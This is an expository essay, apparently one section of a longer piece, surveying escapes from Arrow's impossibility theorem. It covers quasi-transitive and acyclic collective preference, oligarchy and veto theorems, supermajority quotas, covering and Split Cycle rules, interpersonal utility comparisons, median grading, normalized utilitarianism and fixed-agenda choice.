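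Elkind and colleagues cite several older studies which suggest that cycles are also rare in real political elections. Since people's preferences fit a line poorly, this suggests that majority rule often works for some other reason, such as many people sharing roughly the same ranking. But this pattern does not guarantee that the next vote will avoid a cycle.

Discussion might also make people's preferences more alike in the way needed to prevent the conflict. Even if people still disagree about which option is best, they may come to agree on what they are disagreeing about, such as cost, and so arrange the options along the same line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues as evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

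## What if society does not need a full ranking?

If we can't rely on people having similar preferences, we can keep unrestricted domain and ask less of the collective preference. Buchanan objected in 1954 that a society is not a person and need not have a ranking at all. He and Gordon Tullock restated the objection in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* (Econlib), a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They treat a group decision as the result of applying an agreed rule to people's separate choices. They see no reason to expect a series of such decisions to show any order, or to think that order would make them better. The exception is a group whose members share the same goals, but such a group has little need for a theory of how to settle disagreements.

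Plott argues in *Rationality and Relevance in Social Choice Theory* that welfare economics can do without the concept of "social preference." On the other side, Denis (2017) argues in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that Buchanan's critique is faulty. Some economists draw on Buchanan to exempt markets from the theorem, and Denis finds no compelling case for doing so.

Even if Buchanan is right that a society has no preferences of its own, it still has to make choices, and Arrow's later defence of social ordering needs only that. Under a majority cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can control the result. But it doesn't follow that society needs a full weak ordering to avoid this problem.

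### Path independence

Plott (1973) made Arrow's idea precise. Suppose we split a menu into two smaller menus, S and T, choose from each, and then choose again from the alternatives that survive. The choice is path independent if this always gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

Here C(S) is the set of alternatives chosen from S, and it may have several members. Suppose society chooses every alternative in S that does not rank strictly below another in S. Path independence then requires only that the collective preference be quasi-transitive, meaning that strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be.

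For example, suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A ranks above C. This is not a weak ordering, but every path leads to A and B. If we start with B and C, both survive, and A then eliminates C. If we start with A and C, then C drops out immediately.

In general, if an alternative ranks below another on the full menu, we can move up to that other one and keep moving up until we reach an alternative with nothing above it. By transitivity, this last alternative ranks above the one we started with. It survives its own first round, so it is there in the second round to eliminate the one we started with. Any alternative with nothing above it on the full menu survives both rounds.

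This works only if all the tied alternatives go forward. If a chairman broke the ties, he could choose B over A and then C over B, and society would end up with C even though it ranks A above C.

### Oligarchies

Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. One such rule ranks x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to y, and ranks them as tied if people don't all strictly prefer the same one. The resulting strict preference is transitive because each person's is. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, and nobody is a dictator if there are at least two people.

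This rule decides very little. All three alternatives tie at Condorcet's profile, and they also tie if 99 people rank them ABC and one ranks them CBA. If three selfish people divide 60 euros, every division ties with every other, including the one that gives all the money to person 1, because no division is better than another for all three.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen noted that people would not generally find his rule attractive. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper dating from 1969, Gibbard (2014) proved that any rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions with only quasi-transitivity has a unique group of oligarchs. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, so does society, and if any oligarch strictly prefers x to y, society never ranks y above x. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of each deputy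 in the old Polish parliament to block a decision. A dictatorship is the case with one oligarch.

Two steps from the earlier proofs still work because they use only strict preferences. A coalition that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair, and the overlap of two decisive coalitions is itself decisive. In a finite society, we can therefore keep taking overlaps until we reach a decisive coalition that lies inside all the others, and its members are the oligarchs.

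To see why each of them has a veto, suppose that an oligarch prefers A to B but society ranks B above A. Now consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| The oligarch | A, C, B |
| Everyone else | C first, with A and B ordered as before |

By IIA, society still ranks B above A. Everyone prefers C to B, so society ranks C above B, and therefore C above A. Only the oligarch prefers A to C, so the others have overridden him and are decisive without him. This is impossible because every decisive coalition includes all the oligarchs.

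Under the theorem, a rule must give either a few people great power or many people a veto. If the rule treats everyone equally, everyone must be an oligarch, so a single objection prevents a strict collective preference.

Calling two alternatives incomparable instead of tied when the oligarchs disagree about them doesn't help much. *Classification aggregation* (2026) describes a version of Gibbard's result in which people submit weak orderings and society needs only a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. In this version, the only rules that handle each pair separately and respect unanimity are "weak oligarchies".

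### Vetoes

We can weaken the requirement further, to acyclicity, which rules out only cycles of strict preference. This guarantees that every finite set of alternatives contains one with nothing ranked above it.

Acyclicity does not guarantee path independence. Suppose A ranks above B, B ranks above C, and A ties with C. From the full menu, society chooses only A. But if it first chooses between A and B, it eliminates B, the only option ranked above C. A and C then tie, so society chooses both.

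Even if we accept this, somebody still tends to have a veto, though each of the main results needs an extra assumption. In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein added positive responsiveness, May's condition that one person's change of mind is enough to break a tie. With at least three alternatives and four people, an acyclic rule that also satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA must then give somebody a veto on every pair. They also showed that the same condition turns Gibbard's oligarchy into a dictatorship when there are at least three people. If two oligarchs disagree about A and B, society must declare a tie. Under positive responsiveness, a third person who moves from indifference to preferring A should break the tie, but the oligarch who prefers B can veto this.

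Positive responsiveness is a demanding condition for a large electorate, because it excludes any rule that requires more than a bare majority to change something. Donald Brown's result of 1975 does without it but requires at least as many alternatives as people. At least one person must then belong to every decisive coalition. Four people and four alternatives are enough to show why:

| Person | Ranking |
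|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD |
| 2 | BCDA |
| 3 | CDAB |
| 4 | DABC |

Suppose nobody belongs to every decisive coalition. Then for each person there is a decisive coalition without him, so the other three people are decisive together. Now suppose everyone except person 2 prefers A to B, everyone except person 3 prefers B to C, everyone except person 4 prefers C to D, and everyone except person 1 prefers D to A. Each of these groups is decisive, so society's preferences form a cycle through all four alternatives.

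Someone who belongs to every decisive coalition may still lack a veto, because the others might defeat this person on some pairs, though not on all. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that vetoes do follow if we add two conditions, neutrality and monotonicity (extra support never hurts an alternative). As Holliday and Kelley state the result, if we divide the people into no more groups than there are alternatives, at least one group has a veto whenever its members agree. When there are at least as many alternatives as people, each group can be a single person, so somebody has a veto. Later authors derived similar results by replacing neutrality and monotonicity with other weak assumptions.

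These theorems are less damaging when there are many voters and few alternatives. Suppose 100 people choose among four alternatives. If we divide them into four groups of 25, one of the groups must have a veto. If the rule also treats everyone equally, any 25 people who agree must have a veto, but no individual needs one.

### How large a majority prevents cycles?

Setting a quota is one way to give vetoes only to groups of a certain size. Society ranks x above y if the number of people who strictly prefer x to y reaches the quota, and declares a tie if neither alternative reaches it. With m alternatives and n people, this rule never produces a cycle if the quota exceeds n(m − 1)/m. With three alternatives, a quota of more than two-thirds of the people is enough.

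To prove it, suppose there is a cycle. Each step has the support of more than n(m − 1)/m people, so fewer than n/m people fail to support it. A cycle has at most m steps, so fewer than n people fail to support at least one step. Somebody must therefore support every step, so that person's own preferences form a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that everyone has a coherent ranking.

For an electorate of 100, the smallest safe quotas are:

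| Alternatives | Votes needed to rank x above y |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 100 |

The bound is exact. Suppose 34 people rank the options ABC, 33 rank them BCA and 33 rank them CAB. Then 67 people prefer A to B, 67 prefer B to C, and 66 prefer C to A. A quota of 66 gives a cycle. A quota of 67 avoids the cycle because it puts A above B and B above C but leaves C and A tied. The choice still depends on the order in which the options are compared.

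Holliday and Kelley consider such thresholds impractically high for many elections with more than a few alternatives. A legislature comparing only three versions of a bill might find 67 percent acceptable. But with ten candidates, ten voters out of a hundred could prevent any other candidate from ranking above their own candidate, and the rule would often leave many candidates tied.

### Choices without a ranking

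We could also take Buchanan's objection more literally and drop the collective preference altogether. The rule would then only have to determine what society chooses from each menu. Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura studied such rules in 1976 and found that the impossibility results still hold if choices from different menus must be consistent.

Society's choices from pairs of alternatives amount to a preference relation. If an alternative chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it, this relation is acyclic. In a cycle, every alternative is defeated by another, so whatever society chose from the menu of all the alternatives in the cycle would also have to be chosen over the one that defeats it, which is a contradiction. The theorems about vetoes therefore apply to society's choices from pairs.

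Path independence is even more restrictive. Suppose society chooses only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}. We can work out its choice from all three in two ways:

- If we start with y and z, y survives, and x then defeats y. So society chooses only x from the full menu.
- If we start with x and y, x survives, and the last choice is between x and z. So society's choice from {x, z} must be the same as its choice from the full menu.

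Society therefore chooses only x from {x, z}. So its strict choices from pairs are transitive, and Gibbard's theorem again implies an oligarchy, although we never assumed that society had preferences.

The impossibility disappears if we require no consistency between menus. For example, recounting the Borda points for each menu satisfies Arrow's choice version of IIA, respects unanimity and has no dictator, although the winner can change when the menu shrinks. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, similarly describes the conflict as chiefly between independence and "fixity", the requirement that a single social preference determine the choice from every menu.

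Some rules of this kind have a worse defect. The top cycle is the smallest set of alternatives in which every member beats every alternative outside it by majority vote. If one alternative beats all the others, it is the only member. Choosing the top cycle seems like a natural way to deal with majority cycles, but suppose three people have the rankings wxyz, xyzw and yzwx. The majorities form a circle:

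| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| w beats x | 2 to 1 |
| x beats y | 2 to 1 |
| y beats z | 3 to 0 |
| z beats w | 2 to 1 |

The top cycle contains all four alternatives, so z is among those chosen even though everyone prefers y to z. If w is not available, society chooses only x, because x beats both y and z. Adding w to the menu puts z among the chosen alternatives again, although it doesn't make z any better than y. We could remove every alternative that everyone ranks below some other alternative before we look for the top cycle. That eliminates z here, but w, x and y still form a cycle, so society has to choose among them in some other way.

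### Advantages and standards

The results so far keep IIA and relax social ordering. Weakening only IIA runs into trouble too, since weak IIA combined with a full ranking gives somebody a veto when there are at least four alternatives. Holliday and Kelley therefore weaken both requirements at once. In their advantage-standard model, society ranks x above y exactly when

Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y).

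The advantage of x over y depends only on how each person ranks the two. In the simplest version, it is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The advantage of y over x is the same number with the opposite sign. The standard depends only on the rest of the profile and can't be negative, so x can rank above y only if its advantage over y is positive. Every rule that fits the model therefore satisfies weak IIA.

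Any rule that satisfies IIA fits the model with a standard of zero everywhere. Majority rule is one of them, so fitting the model does not by itself prevent cycles. What the model adds is the possibility of raising the standard when other alternatives make the comparison less conclusive. Holliday and Kelley illustrate this with two profiles:

| Profile | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
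| First | ABC | BAC | ABC |
| Second | ABC | BCA | CAB |

In both profiles, A leads B by one vote, and the same people prefer A. In the first, it seems reasonable to rank A above B. The second is Condorcet's profile, where a rule that treats people and alternatives equally can't rank any of the three alternatives above another without creating a cycle. IIA requires the same result for A and B in both profiles. In the model, we can set a standard of zero in the first and at least one in the second.

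Donald Gillies's 1959 covering relation leads to a rule that does this. It ranks x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every alternative that beats x by majority also beats y. The standard that x's advantage over y must exceed is zero if the second requirement holds. Otherwise it is the number of people, which no advantage can exceed. In the first profile, nothing beats A, so A ranks above B. In the second, C beats A but not B, so A does not rank above B.

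Strict preference under this rule is transitive. Suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z. Then x beats y, and everything that beats y also beats z, so x beats z. Everything that beats x also beats y, and therefore z, so x ranks above z. The rule satisfies weak Pareto, treats all people and all alternatives equally, and gives nobody a veto. The resulting choices are path independent.

Gibbard's theorem does not apply to this rule because a coalition that prevails at one profile does not necessarily prevail at others. Persons 1 and 3 get A ranked above B in the first profile but not in the second, although everyone ranks A and B the same way in both. The proof that a coalition's power over one pair extends to every pair therefore fails at its first step.

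The result about weak IIA does not apply to the covering rule, because the rule does not give society a full ranking. Suppose four people have the rankings ABC, ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B and B beats C, each by three votes to one, and A and C tie two to two. The covering rule ranks A above B. It does not rank B above C, because A beats B but does not beat C. So C is ranked neither above nor below A or B, even though A is ranked above B. A full ranking does not allow this, but there is no reason to exclude it in the model, because each comparison has its own standard.

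The covering rule leaves such pairs unranked instead of calling them tied. Arrow had argued that society must be able to compare every pair, because it can't abstain from choosing and some social state will prevail. Holliday and Kelley reply that society can choose any alternative with nothing ranked above it, and that even a complete ranking can leave several alternatives tied for first. They add that the difference may matter later, since a tie might justify tossing a coin, while a missing comparison might be a reason for more discussion.

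The covering rule can leave a great deal open. In one of their examples, with four candidates and six majority preferences, it keeps only one of the six. Two other rules that fit the model keep more:

- Split Cycle finds the majority preference with the smallest margin in each majority cycle and discards it. It keeps four of the six.
- Ranked Pairs goes through the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps five.

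Suppose A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. Split Cycle and Ranked Pairs both keep the first two preferences and drop the third, so A is the only alternative with nothing ranked above it. But they do not rank A above C, because a majority prefers C to A. Their strict preferences are acyclic but not transitive, so path independence fails. The covering rule ranks none of the three above another.

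Holliday and Kelley don't think this is much of a loss. In their example, A beats B by three votes, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. With all three running, it would be unfair to include C among the winners and leave out B, because B and C each lose once by three votes and B has the larger victory. But if B drops out, it is fair for C to win against A, and if C drops out, it is fair for A alone to win against B. Path independence rules out this combination because it lets us begin with A and B, which eliminates B, and then choose between A and C, which leaves C among the winners without B.

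## Does information about strength of preference remove the impossibility?

The rules discussed so far use only people's rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 so that a rule could take strength of preference into account.

### Utilities instead of rankings

In Sen's framework, each person i supplies a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number to every alternative, with higher numbers for those the person likes better. A profile is a list of these functions, and a "social welfare functional" turns each profile into a weak ordering. Arrow's conditions carry over with little change. IIA, for instance, now requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utilities from x and y.

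Some features of the numbers that represent people's preferences may be meaningless. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Sen turned each assumption about which features are meaningful into a condition on the rule. If two profiles differ only in meaningless features, the rule must return the same collective ranking for both.

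| What we assume | Changes that must not affect the collective ranking |
|---|---|
| Only each person's ranking has meaning | Replace Uᵢ with φᵢ(Uᵢ), where each person can have a different increasing function φᵢ |
| Differences have meaning, but only within one person (cardinal non-comparability) | Replace Uᵢ with aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, with each aᵢ > 0 |
| We can compare differences between people (cardinal unit comparability) | Replace Uᵢ with aUᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone |
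| We can compare levels between people, but not differences (ordinal level comparability) | Replace Uᵢ with φ(Uᵢ), with the same increasing function φ for everyone |
| We can compare both (cardinal full comparability) | Replace Uᵢ with aUᵢ + b, with the same a > 0 and b for everyone |

The first row is Arrow's framework. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, uses the formulas in the second and third rows to limit how a designer may add up drivers' costs.

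### Strength without comparison

In the second row, we can measure how strongly each person feels, but only on that person's own scale. Choices between lotteries can supply such a scale. If Ann is indifferent between getting y for certain and a coin toss between x and z, then y lies halfway between x and z on her scale.

A rule that satisfies the condition in the second row can't rank alternatives by adding up utilities, because rescaling one person's utilities can change the ranking. Suppose x gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, and y gives them 0 and 6. The total is 10 for x and 6 for y, so x ranks higher. If we double the second person's scale, which doesn't change their preferences, y gives the two people 0 and 12. Its total is now 12, so y ranks higher.

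Sen's theorem 8*2 shows that no other rule does better. With at least three alternatives, Arrow's impossibility still holds when utilities are cardinal but can't be compared between people.

Information about strength of preference does not remove the impossibility if each person's utilities are on a private scale, because two utilities on such a scale show only how the person ranks the two alternatives. Suppose a person's utilities for x and y are 10 and 0 in one profile, and 51 and 50 in another. Dividing the first pair by 10 and adding 50 gives the second pair. Such a rescaling exists for each person who ranks x and y the same way in both profiles. If everyone does, rescaling the first profile makes all the utilities for x and y match those in the second, so IIA requires the same collective ranking of x and y. The rescaling cannot change the collective ranking, because the zero and unit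 of each private scale are arbitrary. The collective ranking of x and y therefore depends only on how each person ranks them. This is Arrow's original condition, so his theorem implies that there is a dictator.

To know whether a gap of 10 is large for someone, we have to compare it with a gap in another person's utilities, which the second row excludes, or with a gap between other alternatives, which IIA excludes.

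*Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an example of what a rule must ignore under the second row. One person values an item at $100 and another values it at $50. If these are the amounts they would pay, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person. But the condition requires us to treat this case exactly like one in which both value it at $50. Prices provide a common scale, although a rich person may offer more for something that a poor person needs more.

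### Which comparisons allow which rules?

Once we can compare people, several rules satisfy Arrow's conditions. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts, Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. The two best known are the utilitarian sum and ranking alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person, an idea associated with John Rawls's difference principle. They require different comparisons:

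| Utilities of persons 1 and 2 | x | y | Higher sum | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 0 | 4, 4 | x (9 to 8) | y (4 to 0) |
| Square root of every number | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | y (4 to 3) | y (2 to 0) |
| Original, plus 10 for person 2 | 9, 10 | 4, 14 | x (19 to 18) | x (9 to 4) |

Ranking alternatives by the sum of people's utilities requires unit comparability, which means that differences in utility can be compared between people. Adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every alternative's total by the same amount, and multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number preserves the order of the totals. Taking the square root of everyone's utilities can reverse that order, because it changes the relative sizes of the differences.

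Ranking by the worst-off person requires level comparability. Taking square roots preserves who has less than whom, so y stays ahead, but adding 10 to person 2's utilities changes this and puts x ahead.

Level comparability does not by itself favour the worst-off. A rule that ranks alternatives by the utility of the best-off person satisfies the same conditions as one that ranks them by the utility of the worst-off, so choosing between the two requires a further argument about fairness. The conditions also don't specify how to compare people's utilities, whether from prices, questionnaires or user feedback to an AI model. According to *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), wholesale energy markets often rely on an unstated assumption of full comparability, because they treat a unit of energy as worth the same to everyone.

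*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines when the utilities in a profile are comparable between people and gives a reason to treat the sum of such utilities as ethically meaningful. But not every profile meets the definition, so this approach gives up unrestricted domain.

### Grades

Grades convey more than a ranking but do not measure how much better one alternative is than another. Suppose everyone grades each alternative as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Someone who grades A good and B acceptable has the same ranking as someone who grades A good and B terrible, but their grades differ. However, the step from good to acceptable need not equal the step from poor to terrible. If the words mean the same thing to everyone, we can also use grades to compare levels between people.

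We can then rank the alternatives by their median grades. Here the three people have Condorcet's rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (ABC) | excellent | good | poor |
| Person 2 (BCA) | terrible | acceptable | poor |
| Person 3 (CAB) | good | poor | excellent |
| Median | good | acceptable | poor |

The collective ranking is ABC, and it can't be a cycle because the grades have an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of people, at least three, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. IIA holds because each alternative's median depends only on its own grades. If everyone gives x a higher grade than y, x has a higher median. Nobody is a dictator, because if one person grades A above B and everyone else gives them the same two grades the other way round, B has the higher median.

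The restated domain condition requires the rule to handle every combination of grades, but those combinations may not produce every ranking. Morreau (2016), in *Grading in Groups*, points out that Michelin sorts tens of thousands of restaurants into only four categories, from no stars to three, so most of them have to tie.

Majority judgment, a method by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, breaks a tie between median grades by removing the median grade from each alternative and comparing the new medians, repeating this until they differ. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) describes a candidate with the grades 9, 7, 6, 5 and 2. Starting from the median and moving alternately down and up gives the sequence 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. A rival with the grades 8, 6, 6, 6 and 1 has the sequence 6, 6, 6, 1, 8, so it wins at the second step.

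Balinski and Laraki (2017) claim in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* that the method avoids both the Condorcet and the Arrow paradoxes. But it can contradict a majority. In the table above, it ranks A ahead of C although two of the three people prefer C. They don't regard this as a decisive objection, because they challenge majority rule even when there are only two candidates.

The method works best if people grade each candidate without regard to who else is running. Morreau quotes Balinski and Laraki's example of the 2002 French presidential election. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac defeat Lionel Jospin, but were delighted when he defeated Jean-Marie Le Pen. Balinski and Laraki think these voters would probably have graded Chirac acceptable or poor against any opponent. If voters instead grade the best available candidate excellent and the worst terrible, the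 collective ranking of two candidates can change when a third drops out.

Arrow came to see grading as a real alternative. In the Center for Election Science's 2012 *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, he described "another possible way of thinking about it, which is not included in my theorem", in which voters sort candidates into classes such as very good, good and bad. He was inclined to think that scoring with three or four classes was probably the best method, though he had some concern about manipulation.

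### What if people use the grades differently?

Suppose person 2 in the table grades harshly, and a more generous grader with the same opinions would call B excellent, C good and A acceptable. With those grades, all three alternatives tie with a median of good, so A's win depended on how person 2 uses the words.

Morreau illustrates the problem with two job candidates, Jack and Jill, who have each taken two tests. Mr. Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60 percent. Ms. Measly requires at least 85 percent for a B and can give a D for scores up to 65 percent.

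| | Easy's test | Measly's test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63% (B) | 88% (B) | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89% (B) | 64% (D) | 76.5% |

Someone who sees only the grades will choose Jack, although Jill has the higher average.

Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its ranking agrees with the one we would get by combining the graders' estimates directly, for every set of estimates that might lie behind the grades. If all the graders are known to use the same thresholds, some sound rules meet Arrow's restated conditions.

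If we know nothing about the thresholds between grades, no sound rule can use the grades to escape the impossibility, provided that there are at least three items and the method for combining the underlying estimates satisfies IIA. With unknown thresholds, any estimates that could lie behind one set of grades could also lie behind any other set that gives the same rankings. The grades therefore carry no more information than the rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

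Median grading still meets the restated conditions in this case, but we no longer have a reason to trust the result. Morreau compares this to Sen's theorem, since in both cases the rankings are the only information left. But we can do more to give words a shared meaning than to make utilities comparable. Expert panels use written definitions, model examples and calibration meetings. Voters have no such training, and Morreau says that adjusting their ballots afterwards would be tampering.

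His theorem covers only complete uncertainty about thresholds, and he leaves open how much common understanding is enough. In a large electorate, harsh and generous graders might cancel each other out. *The wisdom of collective grading* notes the related trade-off that groups whose members think differently will often also understand the grades differently.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

We can also keep utilities incomparable and use other alternatives to set each person's scale. Relative utilitarianism, for which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms in 1999, assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to the best. It then adds up the results. A person's scaled utility for x is

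(Uᵢ(x) − lowest Uᵢ) / (highest Uᵢ − lowest Uᵢ).

If we multiply Uᵢ by a positive number or add a constant, this fraction stays the same. The rule therefore satisfies the condition that the ordinary sum violated, and Sen's theorem implies that it must break another one, which is IIA. Take the earlier utilities of 10 and 0 for x and 0 and 6 for y, and add an alternative z that nobody prefers to either:

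| Utilities from z | Scaled total for x | Scaled total for y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No z | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | tie |
| 0 and −6 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | x wins |
| −10 and 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | y wins |

In the second row, z is so bad for person 2 that the difference between x and y is small on that person's scale. In the third row, the same is true for person 1. Whether x or y wins therefore depends on z, which nobody wants.

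*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) says that Arrow already noticed this sensitivity in 1951. Dhillon and Mertens deal with it by assuming that the list includes each person's best and worst alternatives from a "universal" set. Adding more alternatives from that set then doesn't change anyone's scale, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that scaling prevents people from outweighing others by reporting enormous numbers. They can still exaggerate within the scale, for example by giving 0 to their favourite's closest rival. Scaling also gives everyone's full range the same weight, even if one person finds the alternatives about equally good and another's life depends on the choice.

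### Two ways to let context in

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two versions of this rule by slightly changing Arrow's conditions. They distinguish Arrow's own version of IIA (preferences about anything outside the menu must not matter) from menu independence (removing an alternative must not change how society ranks the others).

Peitler and Schlag also strengthen Arrow's other requirements. Society must rank lotteries as coherently as an individual does, treat everyone equally, and prefer x to y whenever someone prefers x and nobody prefers y. No rule can meet these conditions and both demands, so they weaken one demand at a time.

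The weakened versions apply only to "comparable" alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, so nobody considers it better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it. If we weaken menu independence in this way, the only remaining rule scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the menu and adds them. If we weaken IIA instead, the only remaining rule also adds scaled utilities, but scales them over all possible alternatives, available or not. Both results require at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people.

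The proof starts from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which implies that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag consider a menu with one alternative for each person, best for that person and worst for everybody else. Equal treatment makes society indifferent among these alternatives, so all the weights must be equal when utilities run from 0 to 1. Adding these alternatives to another menu doesn't change anyone's scale, as long as they are comparable to it, so the equal weights apply there too.

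In the second row of the last table, the two rules differ if z is possible but unavailable. Scaling over the menu gives a tie between x and y, and x wins only if z becomes available. Scaling over all possible alternatives makes x the winner whether or not z is available, but the result changes if people change their minds about z.

The choice of which alternatives to scale over can matter a great deal. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example from David Pearce, in which four children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child dies under x and recovers from an otherwise fatal illness under y. They use the example to argue against IIA, because the four children's preference for x is trivial when compared with alternatives in which one of them dies. If we scale over all these alternatives, x scores 4 and y scores almost 5.

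But if we scale over a menu of only x and y, each child's preferred alternative gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins four to one. With two alternatives, this rule is majority voting, so its choices from pairs can form a Condorcet cycle. Giving up menu independence therefore lets a rule use strength of preference only when the menu includes a suitable alternative to measure it against.

The wider scale also affects comparisons between policies. In another of their examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35 if the law allows separate prices, and everyone $30 if it doesn't. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay, totals $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price. But on a scale where 1 is the surplus each group would get if the price equalled the production cost, which is zero here, a single price lowers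 the students' figure from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. The sum of these scaled figures across buyers favours separate prices if the two groups are the same size, but a single price if students make up less than about 29 percent of buyers.

Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over the menu for bargaining, because people should not have to consider deals that somebody would never accept. For public policy they recommend scaling over all possible alternatives, so that a series of decisions stays consistent. They advise against adjusting the context further to suit each case, because that would let a planner justify almost any choice.

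## What changes if the menu or the preferences are fixed in advance?

Recounting Borda points or rescaling utilities for each menu can change the winner when an alternative drops out. This defect matters only if the group might face more than one menu. A committee filling one post from a shortlist of five needs only a winner from those five, not a ranking that would also work for a shortlist of four. Some welfare economists have instead wanted to fix people's preferences, arguing that society needs a ranking only for the preferences people actually have, not for every profile they might have had.

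### Choosing once from a known list

With a fixed menu X, a rule C assigns each profile p a nonempty set of winners C(p). The rule does not have to rank the losers or determine which alternatives would win on a smaller menu.

If the menu is fixed in advance, most of the case for a social ordering no longer applies. Arrow wanted an ordering so that the community could find the best available alternative on any occasion, and so that the result would not depend on the order in which alternatives were compared. With a fixed menu there is only one occasion, and a rule that uses all the ballots at once doesn't compare alternatives in sequence. The rule still has to pick winners when majority preferences form a cycle, but its choice can't conflict with a choice from another menu, because there is no other menu.

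If the menu is fixed and includes every alternative, Arrow's own version of IIA becomes trivial, since it only requires society's choice from a menu to depend on how people rank the items on it. In *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, Kretz and Puppe (2025) use an example with seven voters to show how this condition differs from consistency across menus. Two voters rank the alternatives xyz, two zxy and three yzx. With two points for a first place and one for a second, y wins with eight points, ahead of z with seven and x with six. If z drops out, x beats y by four votes to three, but this reversal can't happen when the menu is fixed.

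Arrow's example of bread and wine also supports only this weaker kind of independence. Everyone agrees on a distribution that gives wine-lovers more wine and less bread than the others. Then the community loses all its wine. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not get extra bread to compensate, because tastes for unattainable things should not count. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reply that this is a reason to ignore unavailable options, which every rule of this kind already does. It doesn't show that the ranking of two distributions of bread and wine should depend only on people's preferences between those two.

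The Borda count, Split Cycle and the sum of utilities scaled over the menu therefore become defensible. They still have other faults, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies even when the menu is fixed.

### The dictator returns

Hansson (1969), in *Voting and group decision functions*, introduced an independence condition for a fixed menu that brings the impossibility back. Denicolò (1993), in *Fixed Agenda Social Choice Theory*, used a version that concerns pairs:

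- Independence on a fixed menu: for all x and y and all profiles p and p′, if x ∈ C(p), y ∉ C(p), and everyone ranks x against y the same way in p and p′, then y ∉ C(p′).

If x wins and y loses at one profile, the condition requires y to lose at every profile where people are divided the same way over x and y. It doesn't require x to win again, since a third alternative may defeat both.

Hansson's version covers larger sets. If people rank the members of a set Y the same way in two profiles, and each profile has at least one winner in Y, then the same members of Y must win in both. This is equivalent to the version for pairs. If y, a member of Y, won only in the first profile and x, also in Y, won in the second, the version for pairs would make y lose in the first profile too, which is a contradiction.

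The theorem also assumes unrestricted domain and unanimity, which means that y loses if everyone strictly prefers x to y. With at least three alternatives and finitely many people, there must then be a dictator, someone whose strict preference for x over y always makes y lose.

Condorcet's profile (ABC, BCA, CAB) again shows where the dictator comes from. Suppose first that all three alternatives win in that profile, and consider a second profile, ABC, BAC, ACB. C loses in the second profile because everyone prefers A to C. Each voter ranks A and B in the same order as in Condorcet's profile, where both win, so neither can win in the second profile without the other. Since C loses, both must win. Each voter also ranks B and C in the same order in both profiles. Since B wins and C loses in the second, C must also lose in Condorcet's profile, which contradicts the assumption that all three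 win there.

So at least one alternative loses at Condorcet's profile. Because the majorities form a cycle, two of the three people must prefer some loser to some winner. Say that A is that winner and C that loser. By independence, C then loses whenever person 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A. At the profile ACB, CAB, CAB, for example, C loses for this reason, and B loses because everyone prefers A to B. So A wins, although two of the three people rank C first. Person 1 has prevailed over everyone else on one pair, and his power extends to the other pairs much as in Arrow's proof.

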